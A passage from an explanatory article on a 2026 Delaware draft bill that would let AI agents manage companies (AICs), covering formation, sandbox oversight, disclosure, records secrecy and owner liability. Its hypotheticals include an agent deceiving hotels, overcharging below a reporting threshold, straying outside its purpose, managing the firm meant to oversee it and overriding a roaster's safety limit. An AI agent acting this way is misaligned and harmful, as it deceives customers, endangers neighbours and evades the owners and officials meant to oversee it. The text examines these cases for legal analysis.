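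Norm Ai also has a business interest in the proposal, because an AIC would have to keep a log of its activities and the firm has a product that could produce one. According to The Innovation Attorney, the firm's staff encode the limits of an agent's authority, and a second AI system then checks each of the agent's actions against those limits and records the result. If Dana Reed's company owned an AIC that bought coffee beans, for example, she might set a limit of $20,000 an order. The second system would catch an order for $50,000, and its records could later help a court decide whether the agent had authority to place it. Norm Ai also has an affiliated law firm, whose attorneys could review the largest deals.

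An AIC could presumably buy its log from another supplier or build one itself. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also invited other companies that make AI agents to help develop the framework. Sales during the test would be small, but Norm Ai would gain far more if Delaware made the AIC permanent and other states copied it, because every AIC would need records of what its agent did.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed out in July that the article's other author was the official who would run the programme. More information about the partnership may come from Congress. TechSpot reported that James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October 2026 to request documents about the AIC, which could include any agreement with Norm Ai.

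## June 2026: how the draft would set up a company managed by AI

The draft bill has two main parts. Chapter 80 would create the temporary test programme. Chapter 81, the Artificial Intelligence Company Act, covers how to form, run and close an AIC.

Suppose Dana Reed wants an AI agent to run the wholesale side of her coffee business, and state officials have admitted her company, Brandywine Coffee LLC, to the test. Brandywine would form an AIC and become its member. Dana would still own Brandywine.

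### The founding certificate

To form the AIC, Brandywine would file a certificate of formation with the Secretary of State. The Delaware House of Representatives draft allows six items in it and nothing else. Brandywine's might contain:

- the company's name, Brandywine Direct AIC
- the member's name, Brandywine Coffee LLC
- the address of the registered office in Delaware
- the name and address of the registered agent
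- a statement that an AI agent manages the company and conducts its business
- a statement of purpose, such as "roasting coffee and selling it wholesale to hotels and restaurants"

The name would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase, so a hotel could tell the kind of company from the first invoice. The hotel could not use the certificate to find out which software was in charge or to trace the company to Dana, because the certificate names only Brandywine, and an LLC's own certificate need not name its owners.

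The statement of purpose is the item with the most legal effect. An LLC can carry on almost any lawful business, but an AIC has only the powers it needs for the business in its statement. The statement must be "reasonably detailed", so "any lawful business" would presumably be too vague. If the agent found that hotels also wanted tea, Brandywine would have to amend the certificate before the AIC could sell it.

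The draft treats outsiders as knowing everything in the certificate. A tea importer that sold Brandywine Direct $40,000 of tea could not claim it didn't know that tea was outside the AIC's business. It is unclear whether the AIC would still have to pay, because the draft has no rule on contracts that go beyond the statement.

### The operating agreement

An AIC's operating agreement is a private document, like an LLC's. It covers the relations between the AIC and its member and must "summarize the structure, abilities, and training of the AI agent".

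The draft does not specify how detailed this summary must be. If Dana rented a commercial model, she could describe the tools she had given it, but she would know only what the developer had published about its training. Brandywine could alter the agent without amending the agreement as long as the summary stayed correct, so a vague summary, such as "a language model with access to the company's email, bank account and stock records", would stay correct through most upgrades. A detailed one would be more useful in a later dispute, but it could go out of date whenever the developer changed the model.

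The agreement legally binds the AI agent, whether or not the agent has signed it, but this does not change how the software behaves. If the agreement capped orders at $20,000, someone would still have to put the cap into the agent's instructions or, more reliably, into the payment system.

Founders would also have less freedom than they have with an LLC. An AIC's agreement could not allow a second member or change the statement of purpose or the rules on who manages the company.

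### What the agent decides and what the owner decides

Besides running the business, the AI agent could decide to pay profits to Brandywine, provided the AIC kept enough money afterwards.

In return, the agent must "document any action" it takes in a signed record. The draft does not define "action". To fill a hotel's order, an agent might read an email, check the stock, look up the hotel's payment history, quote a price and issue an invoice. Chapter 81 does not specify whether the agent must record every step or only the sale. It also does not require the agent to give reasons. An entry reading "bought 500 sacks at $310 each" would seem to comply, though a court examining a bad purchase would probably want to know why the agent made it.

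Brandywine could read all of these records. Chapter 81 gives customers and lenders no similar right, so they would probably have to sue to see them.

Dana, acting through Brandywine, would choose the agent and could alter it or dissolve the AIC. But Brandywine's membership alone would not entitle it to sign contracts for the AIC. If Dana thought the agent was charging a hotel too little, her main remedy would be to change its instructions.

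An owner might prefer to approve every sale herself. That could conflict with the rule that the manager runs the business, which the operating agreement cannot change. Software that waited for her approval each time might also fall outside the draft's definition of an AI agent, which rules out routine supervision. A cap on large orders would probably be acceptable. The draft doesn't say how much control an owner can keep, so cautious owners who keep more of it would have more reason to worry about breaking the rules.

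Lawsuits are a clearer exception to the agent's control. Zeberkiewicz's draft lets "only the member" start and pursue a case in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, although he told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits. If a hotel refused to pay, the agent could send reminders and prepare the papers, but Brandywine would have to bring the suit. The restriction does not mention cases against the AIC, so the agent could presumably direct the defence.

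Brandywine would also have to run the business itself if the AIC lost its agent, until it designated another one. It would have 30 days to do so. If a developer withdrew the model on a Monday morning, Dana would need to take over the orders, deliveries and payments that day. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the AIC if it still had no agent after 30 days. The draft does not say whether an AIC "lacks" a manager during a two-hour outage, or when the software is running but producing nonsense.

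### Duties of the owner and the agent

Brandywine would owe the AIC "fiduciary duties of loyalty and care", which means it would have to act for the AIC's benefit. It might breach the duty of loyalty by selling the AIC an old roaster at twice its value, and the duty of care by ignoring six months of alarming records.

The Delaware Code lets an LLC's agreement restrict or eliminate such duties. The AIC draft does not expressly permit this, but its list of things an operating agreement cannot do does not include removing these duties. The only liability it bars an agreement from excusing is liability for bad faith, deliberate misconduct or willful violations of law. Brandywine could therefore argue that its agreement had validly excused ordinary carelessness.

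The duties would also be hard to enforce. Brandywine would owe them to the AIC, but only Brandywine could sue in the AIC's name, so it would have to sue itself. A receiver, an outsider whom the Court of Chancery can appoint to close an AIC, might be able to bring the claim instead. While the AIC was open, the duties' one practical effect would be to limit Brandywine's right to reimbursement. An AIC must reimburse its member for the cost of claims that arise from being the member, unless the claim arose from the member's own disloyalty or carelessness.

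Chapter 81 requires the AI agent to follow the operating agreement and the statute, but does not impose duties of loyalty or care on it. A court could still apply those duties to software, because general principles of law fill the gaps in the draft, and they normally require anyone who acts for another to be loyal and careful.

Suing the agent would achieve little, because it has no money of its own. If Dana's cousin Luis managed the company and took secret payments from a bean supplier, Brandywine could sue him for them. If an AI agent favoured the same supplier because of a flaw in its training, Dana could alter or replace the agent, and she might have a claim against its developer under other law. In practice, the agent's loyalty would depend on how its developer and Dana had built and instructed it.

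### What the agent is presumed to know and intend

Many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended. A buyer who sues for fraud usually has to prove that the seller knew a statement was false, or was reckless about its truth, and meant the buyer to rely on it. This is hard to prove about a human manager, and nobody has settled what it would mean for software to know or intend something.

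The Delaware House of Representatives draft handles questions of knowledge and intent through presumptions. A court would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its own acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human being could reasonably have foreseen.

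Suppose Brandywine Direct's agent offers a hotel chain $24,000 of coffee "roasted this week", but the AIC's stock records, which the agent can read, show that the coffee is four months old. The chain buys it, and its guests complain. Under the presumptions, the chain would not have to examine the software to find out whether the agent knew the coffee's age. The court would presume that it did, because its records showed it. The court would also presume that the agent meant to make the offer and meant the chain to rely on it, because any sensible person would expect a buyer to do so.

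Suppose that no record gives the roasting date, but the agent could have worked it out from batch numbers and delivery times. The words "can derive" would cover this case too. They go well beyond Delaware's LLC statute, which defines knowledge as "actual knowledge". A capable model can derive many facts if somebody asks the right question, so an AIC might be presumed to know many that its agent never worked out. An AIC with a more capable agent would therefore be presumed to know much more than one with a simple ordering program, and would face a heavier legal burden.

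The presumption about consequences instead depends on what an ordinary person would have expected, whatever the agent itself could foresee. A crude program would therefore be presumed to have intended an obvious harm even if it could not foresee it. The presumption would not cover a harm that a sophisticated agent foresaw but no ordinary person would have expected, although a customer could try to prove the agent's intention in other ways.

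These rules would help customers, but the draft leaves several points unsettled:

- It is unclear whether an AIC could rebut the presumption of knowledge. One subsection uses "presumed", which usually allows a party to prove the opposite, while another refers to the same rule with the word "deemed", which usually doesn't.
- The rule on knowledge covers both the agent and the AIC, but the rule on intention mentions only the agent. A court would probably attribute the agent's intention to the AIC, as it does with human managers.
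- The draft does not state that the presumptions apply to claims under other laws, such as fraud. They probably would, since Chapter 81 itself rarely depends on what an agent intended.

The presumptions do not extend to the owner, so the draft would not automatically treat Brandywine as knowing what its agent knew. This matters for the separate question of when an owner has to pay.

A customer may not need the presumptions. If the contract promised fresh coffee, the hotel chain could sue for breach without proving what anyone knew.

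### Tax and closure

Dana would pay the state $1,000 a year for the AIC and $400 in annual tax for the LLC, or $1,400 in total. The AIC's first payment would be due on 1 June of the year after formation. An AIC that didn't pay could not sue in Delaware's courts until it did. After three years of non-payment, the Secretary of State would have to cancel its certificate, though an AIC under test would be unlikely to last that long.

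For other state taxes, the draft classifies every AIC as a partnership, even though an AIC can never have two partners. The LLC statute has the same default rule but makes an exception when federal tax law classifies the company differently. The draft has no such exception.

Brandywine could dissolve the AIC at any time. The AIC would also dissolve automatically if it had no member, which would happen if Brandywine dissolved or went bankrupt. An LLC with no members normally has 90 days to find a new one, but the draft gives an AIC no such period. A founder therefore could not use an AIC for Shawn Bayern's plan of leaving a company to its software, because the AIC would start closing down as soon as its owner left.

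A court could also order the company to be dissolved. Besides the lack of an agent, the grounds include having too little money, acting outside the statement of purpose and breaking the law. Creditors, such as suppliers, could apply, and the court could choose a milder remedy.

The member would then have to wind up the business. Brandywine would collect what customers owed, pay the debts and keep whatever was left. The AIC could continue trading for a reasonable time if that raised the value of its assets.

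The AIC could also set deadlines for claims. It can write to its known creditors and give them at least 120 days to submit their claims. If it rejects a claim, the creditor has 90 days to sue. It can also publish a notice in a Delaware newspaper, after which people it does not know about have three years to sue. Suppose the AIC has $90,000, pays the $25,000 it owes, including its last annual tax, and Brandywine takes the remaining $65,000. If a hotel brings a valid $100,000 claim two years later, it can recover at most $65,000 from Brandywine, plus anything still in the AIC.

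The three-year period could outlast the act, which would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. The draft has no rule for claims still open when the act expires.

Once the winding up was complete, Brandywine would file a certificate of cancellation.

### How many people an AIC needs

The future member has to sign the certificate of formation, so Cawley's TechRadar headline is legally wrong about AI setting up the business. Whoever signs affirms under penalty of perjury that the certificate is accurate. An agent may sign for the member, but software is a "person" under the draft only when it is an AIC's manager. An AI agent could therefore fill in the form but probably could not sign it for Brandywine.

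Counting the humans is harder, partly because the two chapters differ on who may own an AIC. Chapter 81 would allow Dana to be the member herself. Chapter 80 would admit only Delaware entities to the test and require the successful applicant to become the member, so during the test the owner would have to be a company such as Brandywine. If Dana had no company, she could form an LLC for a $70 filing fee and apply through it.

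The draft requires humans in three roles. Brandywine's application must name an individual as its point of contact with the officials. Brandywine must also designate a member representative, whose details go to the registered agent. The registered agent must have a human officer or manager at its office.

The draft doesn't stop Dana from being both the point of contact and the member representative. The third person would work for an outside firm and forward the mail, with no say in the coffee business. An AIC could operate with two people, only one of them involved in running it. The headline's "single human" is roughly accurate if it counts only people inside the business.

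This is only slightly more than Delaware requires of an ordinary LLC, which also needs a human contact. According to a Delaware General Assembly bill, that contact can be "a member, manager, officer, employee or designated agent", so an LLC can hire someone for the job.

An AIC's owner could apparently hire its representative in the same way. The representative must accept the authority of Delaware's courts in disputes about the AIC, but the draft does not require the representative to understand the software or monitor it. The draft also sets no limit on how many AICs one person may represent.

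This matters if software also makes the decisions at Brandywine. The draft relies on the member to choose the agent, correct it and take over when it fails. Dana could use Bayern's method and adopt an agreement requiring Brandywine to follow a program's decisions. One piece of software would then supervise another, or itself, while a hired representative signed the papers. A corporation would be less exposed to this problem because its board normally consists of humans.

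The draft forbids an AIC from owning another AIC. It does not mention LLCs owned by an AIC, so an AIC could arguably own an LLC that owns a second AIC.

An AIC might also manage an LLC, because the Delaware Code lets any "entity" do so and an AIC would be an entity. Dana could appoint Brandywine Direct AIC as the manager of Brandywine Coffee LLC if the AIC's statement of purpose covered the work. The AI agent would then be running the company that was supposed to oversee it. During the test, officials could refuse to admit a firm with this structure. If legislators later kept Chapter 81 without the admission process, the current text would not prevent such a structure.

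## June 2026: how the test programme would admit, watch and stop these companies

The officials who could turn such a firm away would sit on the Sandbox Committee, which Chapter 80 of the draft bill would create to oversee the test. Under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, it would have ten voting members:

- the Secretary of State, as chair
- the Chief Justice, who heads the state's Supreme Court
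- the Attorney General
- whoever chairs the AI Commission
- two Delaware lawyers, appointed by the governor
- two people with experience of developing or using AI, also appointed by the governor
- two people appointed by the Secretary of State, with no set qualifications

A decision would need six votes, however many members attended. The governor also appoints the Secretary of State, so the governor would choose seven of the ten members, directly or through the Secretary. Those seven could admit a firm even if the Attorney General and the Chief Justice both objected.

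The committee could suspend statutes passed by the legislature, but the four legislators attending would have no vote. Another legislator might have one, because the chair of the AI Commission has a seat, and Krista Griffith, a state representative, chaired it in 2025.

The Chief Justice's seat on the committee poses a different problem. Disputes over an AIC's deals would go to the Court of Chancery, whose decisions can be appealed to the Supreme Court. A Chief Justice who had voted to admit an AIC would probably have to step aside from any such appeal involving it. Like the other three officials, the Chief Justice could send a substitute to the committee.

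### Brandywine's application

Dana would apply through Brandywine Coffee LLC, describing what the agent would do, how the public would benefit, and the risks to customers and to people who never dealt with the AIC. She would disclose convictions, civil judgments and official investigations involving Brandywine or its key staff. She would also need a testing schedule, a plan for protecting customers' data and proof that both companies had enough money.

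The draft asks for the most detail about how the test would end. Brandywine would need separate plans for a test that ran its full course, one that Dana stopped early and one that officials stopped. The last plan would have to describe emergency measures for halting the agent and explain who would fill the orders hotels had already placed.

The mandatory list does not cover how well the agent performs. The committee would judge whether Brandywine understood its "innovation", the draft's word for a novel business use of an AI agent. It would also judge whether the company had a sufficient plan to test, monitor and end the innovation while protecting counterparties. Officials could also ask for test results, but a company with a good plan might meet the minimum requirements even if its agent performed poorly.

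The Secretary of State, or someone she chose, would act as Sandbox Administrator and have 10 business days from the filing to review the application, consult other agencies and make a recommendation. The committee would have 30 calendar days from the filing to decide. It could extend that deadline once by up to 30 days on its own, or agree with Brandywine to extend it by up to 60 days. The draft has no rule for a missed deadline, so Brandywine could not treat silence as approval.

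If the committee approved, Brandywine would form the AIC and receive a registration number, at which point its test period would begin. Each further innovation would need its own application and fee.

The draft may also offer another way into the programme, because the committee could make agreements with regulators elsewhere under which Delaware would recognize firms those regulators had already authorized. It is unclear whether such a firm would still have to complete the whole application.

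### Which rules the committee could lift

The application must list every Delaware statute, regulation or licence requirement from which the firm wants an exemption. The committee could grant some or all of these exemptions but no others, and its approval order would have to name each one it granted.

If a state health rule required every food business to employ a certified human manager, and Dana wanted an exemption for the AIC, the Sandbox Administrator would have to ask the health agency. The committee would have to accept a refusal. It would apparently also have to deny the exemption if the agency hadn't replied, because the draft binds the committee whenever an agency "does not approve" an exemption.

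This veto is a strong safeguard for rules that an agency enforces, but some statutes have no agency to enforce them. Delaware's commercial code, for instance, generally requires a merchant's goods to be fit for their ordinary use, and buyers enforce this by suing. Read literally, the draft would let the committee excuse an AIC from this requirement without anyone else's consent, though the committee would probably refuse. If it agreed, a hotel that bought a bad batch of coffee from the AIC would have a weaker claim.

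The committee could not lift any criminal or consumer-protection law, and a state cannot waive federal law. Participants could also still be sued for damages. No AIC may engage in banking, but an AIC could work in insurance or investment advice if the committee agreed and the AIC either met the licensing rules or got the relevant agency to waive them.

The programme offers access only to Delaware's market, and a separate clause allows agreements that would let participants operate elsewhere. This suggests that a test would normally stay in the state. If so, Brandywine's AIC could sell to hotels in Wilmington but not in Philadelphia, about 30 miles away.

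### Seven disclosures before a deal

Before interacting with a counterparty, the AIC would have to disclose:

- its owner's name and contact information
- the registration number
- that the state has authorized the innovation, and that the owner and the AIC have the draft's liability protections for deals involving it
- that Delaware does not endorse or recommend the innovation
- that the test is temporary, with its expected end date and a warning that it could end sooner
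- how to complain to the Sandbox Administrator or the Attorney General
- that by making a deal the counterparty accepts Delaware's jurisdiction and agrees to bring any dispute only in the Court of Chancery

The last item could be expensive. A hotel with a $900 complaint about coffee would normally use a small-claims court, but here it would have to go to the state's business court.

The AIC would not have to disclose which rules the committee had lifted. A hotel would not learn from these notices that no certified manager was supervising the roasting, unless the committee used its power to require more disclosures. None of the seven items expressly requires the AIC to reveal that software runs it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that counterparties would know they were dealing with "a temporary, autonomous entity". Counterparties would learn from the notices that the test was temporary, but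 they would have to infer the autonomy from the letters "AIC" in the company's name.

Suppliers would count as counterparties too. To order paper bags from an online shop, the agent would first have to make all seven disclosures, and an ordinary checkout page has nowhere to put them.

### Could an AIC sell to the public?

Under the draft, an innovation "may only be tested with a counterparty", and a counterparty must be an "entity", which excludes individuals. On a literal reading, Brandywine's AIC could sell coffee to a hotel company but not to a hotel guest or a café owner who trades in her own name.

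Those terms would force an ordinary shop, like the AI-run one in San Francisco, to turn away nearly everyone who walked in. It might also have trouble hiring staff, if employing someone counted as testing the innovation with that person.

The definition of "entity" keeps individuals from applying to the programme, and the drafters may not have intended it to exclude them as customers too. Other parts of the draft fit better with sales to the public, since counterparties could complain to the Attorney General about "a consumer protection matter" and participants would remain subject to consumer law. But limiting a first test to businesses would be a sensible precaution, because businesses are generally better able to read seven disclosures and hire a lawyer. The wording is clear enough that a court would probably apply it as it stands.

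Dana could get around the limit by having the AIC sell to Brandywine, which would then sell to the public. The agent could do most of the work, but the shop's customers would be buying from Brandywine. They would not receive the seven disclosures, because the AIC owes those only to its counterparties.

### How officials would watch an AIC

The Sandbox Administrator could ask for any record of the test, and Brandywine would have to produce it promptly. Records include all of the agent's inputs and outputs. Brandywine would have to keep the records it made in the ordinary course of business for at least two years after leaving the programme.

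The draft gives officials access to a lot of evidence but does not require them to look at any of it, and it sets no minimum number of audits. An agent that handled 300 emails a day would handle more than 100,000 a year. The agent would also write many of the records, because an AIC's manager has to document its own actions. Officials would need staff and software to find a problem that the agent had failed to report. The draft's only dedicated source of money for this is the application fee, which must roughly match the programme's costs. If only three or four firms applied, each might face a large bill.

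Brandywine would also have to send periodic reports and promptly notify the Administrator of any "adverse event", which the committee would define by rule. If the committee set a threshold of, say, $10,000 per incident, an agent could overcharge 50 hotels by $150 each without triggering a notice. Two duties are more definite. Brandywine would have to report a failed innovation and what it had done to protect counterparties, and report data breaches to both the Administrator and the state's Consumer Protection Unit.

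### How officials would stop one

Brandywine would have to swear that it had "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its agent, but the draft does not require it to demonstrate this. If Dana rented the model from a developer, she could not switch off the model itself, but she could cut its access to the AIC's email, bank account and ordering system. Officials could not shut the agent down themselves and would depend on her to act.

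The Sandbox Administrator could suspend or expel a participant immediately, without a hearing, and order its AIC dissolved. She would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that the participant was doing, had done or was about to do something that:

- broke the draft's own rules
- was an unfair or deceptive trade practice
- violated state or federal criminal law
- was contrary to public policy or harmful to Delaware or its residents
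- fell outside the AIC's authorized purpose
- fell outside the approved application

These grounds are broad, and the one about Delaware's interests could cover almost anything. But they refer to the participant's conduct, and the participant is Brandywine, not the AIC. If the agent began deceiving hotels without Dana's knowledge, her lawyer could argue that Brandywine had done nothing. Officials would probably answer that Brandywine was responsible for the test, but their case would be stronger if the rule named the AIC and its agent.

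The draft also gives officials more power to dissolve an AIC than its supporters have described. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that officials could "ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it". They could, but the draft also lets the Administrator order the dissolution herself. Patibanda-Sanchez's own office would hold that power, which her article didn't mention.

Brandywine could appeal a suspension or expulsion to the Sandbox Committee. The Secretary of State would chair the appeal, and the draft does not require her to step aside if she made the original decision. The Administrator could put that decision on hold during the appeal. Brandywine could not appeal the committee's ruling.

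Decisions on applications would be final too. The draft exempts the programme from Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act, which normally lets people challenge an agency's decisions in court. The committee could also make rules without the act's usual public notice and comment, and the Administrator could issue emergency rules lasting 60 days on her own. A firm could probably still bring a constitutional claim, which a state statute cannot rule out.

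The best argument for these powers is the need to act quickly. An official who learns that an agent is emptying its customers' accounts can't wait weeks for a hearing. That justifies acting before a court reviews the decision, but it doesn't justify ruling out review altogether or preventing a business that competes with an AIC from challenging an unfair exemption.

### Three years on the calendar

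The programme would open up to six months after enactment, or earlier if the Sandbox Administrator published a notice. It would last 30 months from that opening, and each test could last up to 24 months. The whole act would expire 36 months after enactment. If the governor signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the dates would be:

| | If the programme opened early | If it opened as late as possible |
|---|---|---|
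| Programme opens | 1 October 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Last registration date for a full 24-month test | 1 April 2028 | 1 July 2028 |
| Programme ends | 1 April 2030 | 1 July 2030 |
| Act expires | 1 July 2030 | 1 July 2030 |
| Final report due, if a test runs until the programme ends | 1 October 2030 | 1 January 2031 |

Only firms that registered in the first six months would get the full 24-month test. If Brandywine applied on 3 January 2028, the committee would normally have to decide by 2 February, leaving the firm plenty of time to register within that period. A firm that registered on 1 January 2029 would have at most 18 months. It might argue that the draft promised it 24, but the programme and the act would no longer exist after those 18 months.

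A participant that gave at least 30 days' notice before its test period ended could take up to 60 days afterwards to stop, while one that gave no notice would have to stop at once. If a firm used its full 24 months and finished on the programme's last day, the act could expire before the firm's 60 days began.

The timing of the final report is a worse problem, because the committee would have six months after the last test to publish it, and by then both the act and the committee could have expired. Even if the programme opened on the day of signing, a test that ran to the end of the programme would put the deadline at 1 July 2030, the day the act expires. The General Assembly's regular session ends on 30 June, so legislators would have to decide whether to extend the act before the report was due, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez said that the programme would leave them "a full record"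 for that decision. The committee could solve this by ending the tests early or publishing before the deadline, but the draft does not require it to do either.

The draft also leaves unclear what would happen to an AIC that still existed when the act expired. The end of a test does not dissolve the AIC, and the draft gives each AIC "perpetual duration", subject to other Delaware law. But the chapter under which the AIC was formed would no longer be in force, and the draft has no procedure for turning an AIC into an LLC.

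Suppose Brandywine's AIC had leased a warehouse until 2032. On 2 July 2030, the landlord would not know whether the tenant still existed, who could sign for it or whether Brandywine was still protected from the AIC's debts. The act would require Brandywine to keep performing any continuing duties under the test or find somebody else to do so, but that requirement would expire with the act. It would be safest for Dana to dissolve the AIC before then.

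### Records closed to the public

The draft would give officials a great deal of information about the companies but make very little of it public. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez presented the programme as a way to test AI commerce "in daylight, under supervision", and Delaware News had promised in 2025 that the oversight body would ensure transparency and accountability.

Every record that a firm submitted or that officials obtained from it, including applications and periodic reports, would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Officials could share the records with state, federal and foreign regulators, grand juries and the state's auditors, but the General Assembly is not on the list. The four legislators on the committee could read the records but would have to keep them confidential, so their colleagues would vote on the AIC's future without seeing the records.

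Complaints would also be secret. A hotel thinking of buying from Brandywine's AIC could not use a records request to find out how many earlier customers had complained to the state or what investigators had found.

There are good reasons to keep some of this private. An application would contain security plans and staff members' legal histories, and the agent's records would include customers' data and Brandywine's prices. Firms might not apply if competitors could read this information. But Delaware's public-records law already protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The draft goes much further by withholding every submitted record from the public, even those containing nothing sensitive.

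Delaware already closes the records of some state examinations. An opinion from the Delaware Department of Justice (2024) cites a statute that does this for unclaimed-property examinations, in which the state checks whether companies are holding money that belongs to other people. Those examinations exist to recover money, but the sandbox is supposed to teach legislators and the public whether AI agents can safely run companies, so secrecy would do more harm there.

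An AIC's certificate of formation would be public. The committee's approval orders probably would be too, because the committee would write them itself. The committee could publish interim reports on the number of applicants, the general kinds of innovation and the results, but it would not have to. A final report would be compulsory, though the draft does not require it to include complaints, losses or the number of AICs that officials had stopped.

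### What Utah publishes about its AI tests

Utah already runs a sandbox for AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to one company's product for a limited time. As in Delaware's draft, the agency that enforces the rule has to agree. But Utah doesn't create a new kind of company, and the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that its agreements "do not grant a liability shield".

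The best-known test involves Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions a doctor has already written. Utah published the signed agreement, so anyone can check which rule the state relaxed and what it asked for in return. The agreement includes the full list of drugs and the figures the company must report every month.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has also published results. About three months after the tool went live, its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but said that outside testers had found potential weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. Human practitioners still had to authorize every request. The office said it did "not yet have robust evidence on benefits" because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later.

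This openness allowed a public argument about the test. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The state published a reply dated the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The office has also announced changes to the agreement, including the removal of two drugs from the list. Doctronic had needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could seek approval for lighter supervision, and it now needs 250 for each group of drugs. The office doesn't attribute these changes to the board's letter, but doctors and patients can at least see what changed.

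In October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state was adding tests in fields such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The office says evaluators from outside the state government will also vet new proposals.

Utah's law sets stricter rules for supervision and reporting than Delaware's draft. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires the state's AI policy office to audit participants regularly and to report its findings and agreements to a legislative committee every year. Each agreement lasts at most 12 months and can be extended up to twice, by a year each time, so officials have to reconsider a test at least once a year. Delaware's draft would let a firm run for 24 months on a single approval.

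Utah isn't open about everything. The state treats application materials as protected records, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Contact Us* page. The office can also end an agreement "at any time and for any reason", which gives a company even less security than Delaware's list of grounds.

Utah publishes much that its statute does not require. Delaware's committee could likewise post its approval orders and issue regular interim reports. But if it chose not to, Delaware residents would have no right to see a firm's reports, even on request.

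## June 2026: who would pay when the AI causes harm

If an AIC's agent caused harm, the AIC would owe the damages. The hardest question in the draft bill is whether its owner would also have to pay, because two sets of rules in Chapter 81 point to different answers. James Comer, the congressman who requested documents about the plan, later charged that owners could escape responsibility. His charge is a fair description of the text for many kinds of harm, but on one reading the owner would have to cover almost everything.

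### What the shield covers

Under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, an AIC's debts are "solely" its own. Being the member does not by itself make anyone liable for them, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise".

A further clause blocks two arguments that injured people use against a company's owner, provided the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the agent acted. The first is that the company was only the owner's instrument. The second relies on agency law, under which someone who has another person act for them is responsible for the result. Dana Reed's Brandywine Coffee LLC would otherwise be exposed to both, since it would choose the AIC's agent, instruct it and be able to replace it.

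Too little capital would therefore not automatically make Brandywine liable. The injured person could make the two arguments again but would still have to win one of them. The law firm Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026) lists a failure to keep the AIC capitalized among the "fairly limited exceptions" to the shield, which is right only in this weaker sense. The Innovation Attorney also treats keeping a log and warning counterparties as conditions of the shield. The draft requires both, but the owner keeps the protection even if the AIC neglects them.

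### When the owner would pay anyway

However much money the AIC had, Brandywine would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft defines "willful" more broadly than the usual sense of "deliberate", so it also covers a person who "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. Suppose Dana tells the agent to describe all its coffee as organic and never checks whether the beans qualify. She may not mean to break any labelling law, but a coffee seller should know that such laws exist.

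The outcome is less clear if the agent broke the law without any prompting. To be held responsible, Brandywine must have "used" the AIC to commit the violation, which suggests that it must have done something itself. But the definition depends on what "the person committing the violation" should have known. That person could be the AIC, and the draft presumes that the AIC knows whatever its agent can derive. On that reading, an owner would be responsible for many violations it had nothing to do with, so a court would probably require some involvement by Brandywine.

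The owner would also be liable if it "caused or allowed" business that it knew or should have known was outside the statement of purpose. Brandywine Direct AIC's statement covers roasting coffee and selling it wholesale. If the agent started repairing hotels' espresso machines and a badly repaired boiler burst, six months of repair invoices in the records would make it hard for Dana to claim ignorance, even if Dana had never read them.

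Finally, the draft leaves Brandywine liable under other law for its own conduct. If Dana let the agent control a gas-fired roaster without testing it, or ignored three reports of overheating, an injured neighbour could sue Brandywine for negligence and might sue Dana personally. This could be the most useful claim for victims, because an AIC's owner selects, sets up and corrects its manager. But the neighbour would have to show that a reasonable owner would have done more, and nobody has yet settled how closely an owner should watch an autonomous agent.

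### How an ordinary LLC compares

Courts sometimes make an LLC's owner pay as well, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Delaware judges consider whether the company had enough money for its business, whether the owner drained its funds or ignored its formalities, and whether it was just a front. They also look for fraud or a similar injustice, so having too little money is not enough by itself. The results are hard to predict, and Barnard and Oh (2026) write in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* that the remedy "lacks coherence and consistency".

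An AIC's owner would have more certainty than an LLC's owner in one respect, because adequate capital would defeat the instrument argument outright instead of being only one factor in the case. The AIC's owner would be worse off in other respects, because the LLC statute has no equivalent of the "should have known" exceptions and does not require owners to keep funding the company.

With an AI agent as manager, victims would have one fewer defendant to collect from, because the agent has no money. If Dana's cousin Luis were the manager and carelessly let the roaster catch fire, the neighbour could sue both him and the company, and that risk would give Luis a reason to be careful.

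### The five-part capital test

An AIC is adequately capitalized on a given day only if it:

- can continue as a going concern, meaning that it can stay in business
- has sufficient capital for the businesses it is in
- can pay its debts as they fall due
- has assets greater than its liabilities plus the minimum capital amount
- has cash, or securities it can quickly turn into cash, at least equal to the minimum capital amount

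Liabilities include contingent ones, which depend on a future event such as losing a lawsuit. Cash that the AIC has pledged to a lender does not count.

The last two parts can be calculated, but "sufficient capital" is a matter of judgment. A $100,000 reserve might be enough for a company that only takes orders but far too small for one that runs gas-fired equipment next to other people's buildings. A judge would usually decide this after an accident, when any amount that didn't cover the damage may look insufficient.

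Brandywine's protection could also change from day to day. If a hotel paid late and the AIC's cash fell to $98,000 on a Tuesday, below a minimum of $100,000, Brandywine would have weaker protection for whatever the agent did that day. The draft doesn't specify whether the victim would have to prove the shortfall or Brandywine would have to disprove it.

### A $2 million fire

All the figures in this example are invented. The minimum capital amount is $100,000. Brandywine Direct has assets of $300,000, including at least $100,000 in cash, and owes $150,000. Its agent overrides a roaster's temperature limit, causing a fire that does $2 million of damage to the print shop next door.

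| | Before the fire | After the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Liabilities | $150,000 | $2,150,000 |
| Assets must exceed | $250,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Result | Passes by $50,000 | Short by $1,950,000 |

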